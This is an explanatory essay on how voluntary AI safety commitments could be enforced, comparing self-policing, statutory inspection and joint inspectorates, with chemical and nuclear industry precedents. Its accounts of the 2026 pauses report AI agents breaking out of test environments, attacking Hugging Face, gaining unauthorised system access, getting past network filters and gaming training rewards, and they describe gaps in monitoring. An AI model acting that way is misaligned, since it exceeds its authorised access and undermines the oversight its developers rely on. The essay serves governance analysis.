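# How voluntary AI safety commitments can be enforced: self-policing, statutory inspection and jointly appointed inspectors

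## What AI developers have promised and what enforcement has to do

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety practices that a company makes without being legally required to. Most such promises in AI come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have promised governments and the public to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and to guard the models against theft. Many have also said they would hold back a model they could not make safe. In September 2026 six companies added a promise to bring in outside auditors.

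The companies made most of these promises without saying who would check them or what would follow a breach. There are three broad ways to fill the gap: the companies can police themselves, a public authority can inspect them under statute, or inspectors appointed jointly by the companies and another party can inspect them under a contract. Which of these can work depends heavily on exactly what the companies promised.

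### The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them in full. The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made sound and images, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The other two commitments, to research societal risks and to use AI against problems like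 cancer and climate change, are closer to statements of purpose.

Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the commitments cover most major models released since then. It could also mean the time of each new release, in which case they don't cover a new model slightly less powerful than a rival's. The examples favour the first reading, but nobody was responsible for deciding between the two.

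A bigger gap, which Ee and O'Brien (2023) identified in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, is that the companies promised to red-team their models but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release them. The commitments do not require a company to brief its senior people on the results before that decision, or to let outside experts test the final version instead of an earlier one that further training may change. A company could find something alarming, write it up, release the model anyway and still have kept its commitments. Fortune (2023) also reported, on the day of the announcement, that some of the commitments call for third-party oversight but give no detail on who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

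The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple later became the sixteenth. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked all sixteen whether they would keep to the pledges under the next president. Only some said they would (FedScoop, *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024), and nobody could require the rest to answer.

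### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, tied companies' decisions about their models to test results. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, a wider group than in 2023, including Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, assess whether a model has crossed them, and decide in advance what it would do if one had. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

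On paper, a bad test result now has a consequence. But the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its safeguards suffice, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate". Under the last numbered commitment, the company explains how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether it follows its own policy. A company can therefore meet this commitment by stating that it involves no outsiders.

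Under the one Seoul promise with a deadline, each company would publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. A framework sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve published frameworks. All twelve contain some safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for revising the policy. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a planned deployment, and only eight have conditions for halting development.

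The wording of the commitments varied just as much. In the versions METR surveyed, Meta would stop developing a model that it assessed as having reached its critical risk threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI would not deploy a model at its "High" capability level until OpenAI itself judged that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. xAI outlined thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it could ignore them without breaking its commitment. California law has since required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each developer still writes its own.

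### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement on frontier AI that President Donald Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it is one page long, plus signatures. The six executives were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

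In the summer before the signing, several developers admitted that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In the most prominent case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. These incidents explain some of the wording.

The White House Accord centers on four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The bottom layer is internal controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and "alignment" (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, during both training and deployment. Monitoring during training goes further than the 2023 red-teaming promise, which concerned major public releases,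 and it matters because a model can do damage in testing, before any customer has seen it. The same layer includes the only promise about an outcome, which is that the company ensures its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The first layer above the controls is an internal team, which checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended" and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same thing. An auditor who asks whether controls work as the company intended is measuring the company against its own design, so weak controls that work exactly as designed would pass. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find. The findings stop at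 the board. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* pointed out that the White House Accord contains no duty to publish audit results.

The accord also establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*. Six companies can therefore hire six auditors who run six different tests, and nobody could compare the results. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky as saying that the signatories did not define the main terms "alignment" and "robust internal controls" or offer a way to measure them.

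Trump called the arrangement "morally binding" and said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He also spoke of naming an overseer and a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An overseer without powers would be of some use, because they could still ask awkward questions, but they could not enforce the commitments.

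How firmly the companies bound themselves, even morally, is open to dispute. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The negotiator argues that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because no conduct could prove them false, and finds "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the companies also declare themselves "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. But they are still committing only to what they believe they should do, which falls far short of a term that an outsider could check.

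The most checkable terms came two months later. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss implementation, and CNA (2026) carried the White House's account of the dates they settled on:

- By 31 December 2026 each company forms its internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the same day the companies announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
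- By 31 January 2027 the companies have minimum standards for those controls. By then they also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance with the White House Accord.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so each will start work, and perhaps agree its terms of engagement, with no common measure of what it is auditing. The promises also vary in strength, since the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "aim" for the board review. Still, the dates let people outside the companies check, for the first time, whether a specific step has been taken on time.

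### Five tasks of enforcement

To enforce a promise, somebody has to do five things:

1. make the promise specific, so that people can tell a breach from compliance;
2. observe what the company does;
3. judge the conduct against the promise;
4. impose a consequence for a breach;
5. check the correction, since a fine that leaves the fault in place has protected nobody.

Remediation means that the company corrects, by a set date, a fault that an inspection found, and that someone checks it has done so. The law that governs CFIUS agreements addresses enforcement at the drafting stage, by requiring every agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

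A promise has to be specific before the other parts of enforcement can work. One agreement promises "robust internal controls", but an inspector would not know which records to request, because a quarterly memo and a live monitor on every training run are both internal controls. Even if the company handed over everything, the inspector would have no standard for "robust", and the company could answer any criticism by saying that it meant something else. Without an agreed standard, a penalty would look arbitrary, and nobody could certify that the company had corrected the problem.

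An inspector can check the promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 by asking for the contract and reading the date on it. Judging whether the company kept the promise then takes a minute. This promise has no consequence attached either, but if it had one, the company would have little room to argue over whether it applied. The company could fully correct a missed deadline by signing the contract late.

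A commitment to complete an outside review by a set date can be precise and still require little, since a company could meet it by hiring a small firm for a week's light review. Dates and documents are easier to specify than the conduct people worry about. The capability thresholds in the safety frameworks are only partly precise. In the version METR surveyed, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That identifies the user and the harm but leaves whoever reads the test results to decide what "significantly" means. OpenAI's nearest equivalent requires the help to be meaningful compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, a baseline that an outside assessor could at least begin to design an experiment around.

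Companies can also make their promises about controls specific enough to verify. A company might promise, for example, that during every hacking evaluation it will block all connections to outside networks, log every attempted connection, and keep the logs for a year. An inspector could check each of these measures in an afternoon.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping promises loose. The 2023 commitments describe the testing of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul commitments let companies change their approach, if they give public reasons, because the science is still developing. The National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. These points are probably right, so the details can't all be settled when a commitment is signed, and someone will have to keep filling them in for years. If the company always does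 this itself, it can narrow what it promised without breaking the commitment.

### Three designs

The three enforcement designs differ in who performs each task.

| Task | Self-policing | Statutory inspection | Joint inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the promise specific | The company | The legislature or a regulator | The companies and the other party, in a contract |
| Observing conduct | Company staff, or a checker the company hires | Public inspectors with legal powers of entry and inquiry | Inspectors whom both sides appoint |
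| Judging it | Management or the board | The authority, subject to the courts | The inspectors, with arbitration of disputes |
| Imposing a consequence | The company | The authority or a court | The parties, on terms agreed in advance |
| Checking the correction | Company staff, or the hired checker | Public inspectors | The jointly appointed inspectors |

In self-policing, the company sets the rule, checks itself or hires the checker, and decides the consequence. The White House Accord is self-policing despite its external auditor, because the company picks the auditor and the company's board decides what to do with the report. Wheeler (2026) makes the same complaint in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, arguing that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Auditors do have reputations to protect, and a company that signs in front of the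 cameras has more to lose by backsliding. But both pressures work best when outsiders learn what the auditor found, and here the company decides whether they do.

In statutory inspection, a public authority has legal powers to enter premises, investigate and impose sanctions. Its main advantage is that the authority can act without the company's consent, but this also means a legislature must be willing to grant those powers.

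In a joint inspectorate, companies appoint and oversee inspectors together with another party whose interests differ from theirs, such as a trade union. A signed agreement gives the inspectors contractual access, which is the right to enter premises, see records and question staff. Disputes go to binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides the case and courts enforce its award. A company can choose whether to sign, but after signing it cannot simply withdraw because an inspection goes badly.

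Real arrangements can combine these approaches. Under California's rule on safety frameworks, each developer writes its own policy, as in self-policing, but has a statutory duty to comply with it.

Labour law is a useful comparison because it has long used both public inspectors with statutory powers to enter private workplaces and agreements in which employers accept checks they do not control alone. It differs from frontier AI oversight in three ways. Many workplace hazards, such as a locked fire exit or an unguarded machine, are visible to a trained visitor. Labour inspectors must cover a great many workplaces, while frontier AI has a handful of companies. Labour law can also often draw on an organised workforce that faces the danger itself and has reason to report it.

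## Self-policing by AI developers and its record

AI developers already police themselves, so their record can be examined. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the easiest to trace because Anthropic has logged changes to it since the first version in September 2023.

### One threshold from draft to rewrite

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI systems that can do AI research. Anthropic worries that such systems could speed up progress so much that no one could assess the risks in time. It added this threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels the following March. A model reached the lower level if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI). Anthropic then had to explain in writing how it had reduced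 the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. The company alone decides where to set the thresholds and what it must do when a model reaches them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to the text, and the board approves them.

Staff next test each model, and they choose the tests. Until October 2024 Anthropic had to run tests specified in advance. Since then it has had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, a change it made because fixed tests can miss new risks. A weak test can also keep a model below a threshold unintentionally, for example when nobody has prompted the model well. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal, and nobody else was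 in a position to dispute this.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and the company can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the management, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose.

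On 10 February 2026, shortly before this procedure took effect, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research level. It conceded that ruling out that level was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models this capable whether or not they reached that level.

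Anthropic also controls what the public reads. It can remove material from a Risk Report for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons. It must commission an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted", and people within its own governance decide whether both conditions are met. Anthropic tightened these rules slightly in April 2026. The trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who are free to publish their criticisms. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 8 July no longer guarantees the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It promises that version to at least 200 employees, because some of the material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

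Finally, the company can rewrite the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic abolished the lower threshold and kept a much higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April it specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold while overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the onset of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is some evidence against that, so this may well be the better definition. Still, the company that would have to act on the threshold changed it three times in under five months without needing any outsider's agreement.

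### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Outsiders can at least check what companies publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments lacked criteria, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models or runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

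A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

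The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

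Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen got zero, and none got more than two of the three available points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because even if the other five companies had all got two points, the average would be below 21%.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof of protection. The companies had promised to secure the weights but not to publish how, and publishing too much could help a thief. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough for two points, so the need for secrecy only partly excuses the zeros.

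The high marks need to be read just as carefully, because nobody checked whether the companies' documents were true. The commitment to mark AI-made sound and images had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies with no audio or image models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

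The scores are better evidence of what companies choose to disclose. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies seem to disclose most when the information also helps to advertise their products. A regulator or buyer who relied on voluntary disclosure would learn least about security, where a failure could do the most damage.

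### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most disputed change to any safety framework so far on 24 February 2026. Until then, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, had required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

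In its rewritten policy, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that the risk has been contained by every competitor that has such a model or soon will. It will then delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Anthropic decides whether the evidence is clear or strong enough, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell.

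Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate that favoured competitiveness. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that meeting its highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

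All three reflect a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some dismissed AI companies' safety commitments as worthless, reasoning that if Anthropic couldn't keep such a promise, no one else would.

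People disagree about how firm the promise was. Williams and Freund point out that earlier versions contained an escape clause in a footnote. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic later widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless read the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

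Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They preferred an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they noted that the company had not weakened the safeguards already in place. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. But they thought dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company draws far more scrutiny for breaking such a pledge than for admitting high risk in a report.

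They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Any framework in which the company judges its own results has this flaw, and more serious promised consequences make it worse.

Anthropic's argument about competition is probably sound, but it counts against self-policing. If a careful company cannot keep a burdensome promise without falling behind rivals that have made none, then someone has to bind the rivals too. Anthropic more or less accepts this in its rewritten policy, where it suggests that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

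### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew the pledge, it paused anyway, and so did OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using internet-connected tools, then let the work resume case by case. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

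Anthropic also paused work after incidents. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking evaluations, and Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and had paused the riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

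Some of Anthropic's restraint came before those incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after finding that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month, and took more than 10% of them out of use until it had fixed them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps are better evidence of self-restraint than the August pauses, because public embarrassment had not forced Anthropic to take them.

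OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is an example of a developer applying its own safety framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company's framework required the slowdown.

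On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In one of its tests, which imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never tried. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, with tighter limits on advanced hacking work (*Safety overview*, 2026). The delay was real, but OpenAI set the threshold, designed that test and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

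Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got past network filters on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. Reuters then carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a product weeks before its release was probably the most expensive of these decisions. OpenAI stopped a release because of a bad test result, as the Seoul commitments asked companies to do.

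These episodes show that AI companies will sometimes give up speed for safety. Both companies made real sacrifices, and they did so before the White House Accord existed. The Astra slowdown is a slightly weaker example of self-policing because California law already required OpenAI to follow its published framework, but the company still judged for itself whether the framework applied.

It is harder to predict what the companies would do next time. The August pauses came after harm or near-harm to outsiders. The two companies also slowed down within weeks of each other, so neither fell far behind its closest rival. Anthropic had said in February that it could not promise to stop while competitors carried on, and it did not face that situation in August.

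Outsiders also know about the August pauses almost entirely from the companies themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability: others can observe an organisation's conduct, a competent body can make it justify that conduct, and the same body can impose consequences. The companies' posts supplied some information, but no outside body confirmed which training runs had stopped or could have ordered them to stay stopped. Anthropic planned an independent review of its incidents by METR, which could explain what went wrong without establishing that the pause was as broad as the company described. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of the whole industry.

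### Expertise, speed and room to revise

The best argument for self-policing is that developers know their own systems and can see everything those systems do. Anthropic's staff caught the reward-gaming in February because they noticed the model writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code, which a visiting inspector could easily have missed. When Anthropic later looked for break-ins, it was able to review 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents.

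But the company started that search only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic had monitored its internal agents but reviewed only a sample of most evaluation transcripts, and the largest gap in its monitoring was evaluations run by third parties. Its human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". OpenAI had a similar gap because it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some tool-using runs unmonitored. Expertise helps a company investigate a problem it has noticed, but both companies had focused their monitoring in the wrong places, and an outside reviewer might have asked about the evaluations sooner.

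Speed is the stronger argument for self-policing. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one evening and announced it, with new restrictions, the next day. Under its new monitoring system, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outside authority that had to gather evidence and hear objections first could hardly act as quickly. Any sensible design would therefore leave the power to make emergency pauses with the company. Resuming training is less urgent, and an outsider could check the safeguards before it resumes without slowing the first response.

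A company can also fix a bad rule quickly. Anthropic's first policy required testing every three months, which rushed its evaluators, so the company extended the interval to six months. The policy also achieved some of its aims. Anthropic credits it with leading the company to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

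But the same freedom lets a company loosen a rule just as it takes effect. In May 2025 Anthropic first activated ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that includes a standard for protecting model weights. That same month it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is plausible, and Anthropic published the change, but it did not have to persuade anyone outside the company before the narrower standard took effect.

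## Industry self-regulation and company-hired auditors in other sectors

Companies in other industries have tried to add an outside check to self-policing, either by joining an industry body that sets common rules or by hiring an auditor. Both methods are decades old, and researchers have measured how they affected companies' conduct.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the whole chemical industry, because most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a scheme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

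The scheme's six codes contained over 100 management practices, but they set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could comply by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes.

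King and Lenox tested whether the scheme worked, using a federal database in which US factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. At any given time after the scheme began, between 130 and 160 of those companies were members, and the others were the comparison group. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

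Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they did not claim that the scheme had made its members worse. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were also more likely to belong.

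The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions as a whole did fall by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990. But the speed-up came from non-members, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have turned outsiders' attention towards the companies that hadn't joined, in which case membership partly protected companies from scrutiny.

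The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in companies' progress, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also measured toxic releases, not accidents or worker injuries. Still, the public had historically worried most about toxic releases, and it found no sign that the scheme reduced them.

Their explanation is opportunism. If an association can't keep out poor performers, they will join to hide among better companies. If it can't observe what members do, some will formally adopt the codes but skip the expensive parts. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding. A bad reputation hurts the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave repairing it to the others.

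The industry later changed the scheme. By 2002 its defenders could say that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme included third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to improve the scheme, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

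The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. Its members scored highly on the 2023 White House commitments, but those scores measured disclosure at a single date. To find out whether membership changes a company's behaviour, researchers would need years of comparable data on members and non-members, collected under a legal duty to report, like the data King and Lenox had.

### The nuclear operators' institute

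US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter public regulation. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of the institute, describes it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the utilities.

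The institute's inspections are much more demanding than the chemical companies' self-assessments. Around 2010 it inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team studied data from the site for two weeks, spent two weeks there watching how people ran and maintained the plant, and then took a week or two to write and review its report.

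The institute grades each site from 1 (best) to 5 but does not publish the grades. Once a year, its president shows every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose site has received a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, then chairman of a utility that owned a nuclear plant, as saying there was "no question that CEO involvement is the key" to the institute's success.

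A site with a bad grade also costs more to insure. The utilities insure their plants against property damage and lost power through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees the grades and takes them into account when it sets premiums. The company also expects its policyholders to belong to the institute or show that they have equivalent oversight, so a utility that left in protest might lose its insurance.

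This self-regulation is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants and can fine their owners. The institute issues no regulations and has no legal authority over utilities, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that the institute relied on federal authority to be effective, contrary to Claims Journal's argument that federal authority and penalties were not what made it work. From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the plant, including employees asleep on the job. The institute scheduled extra inspections and meetings and sent letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but did not get a satisfactory response. Peer pressure had not fixed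 the problems after more than two years, and the plant stopped only when the commission ordered it to shut down in 1987. Peer pressure had a strong effect after that, when the institute helped to force out several executives by condemning the company's recovery plan.

The institute's overall effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. This measures reliability, which is related to safety but isn't the same thing. Every nuclear utility belonged to the institute, so there was no comparison group, and public regulation was changing at the same time. Rees's favourable judgement therefore rests on a detailed history, while King and Lenox could compare companies inside and outside Responsible Care.

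### What secrecy buys and costs

The institute defends its confidentiality by arguing that people speak more openly to inspectors when their answers will stay private. It also holds plants to a higher standard than the law does, and its officials told GAO that if it published every shortfall, utilities would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal requirements. This argument is reasonable and probably applies to AI developers too, whose staff might admit in a private review to a near miss that they would never describe in public.

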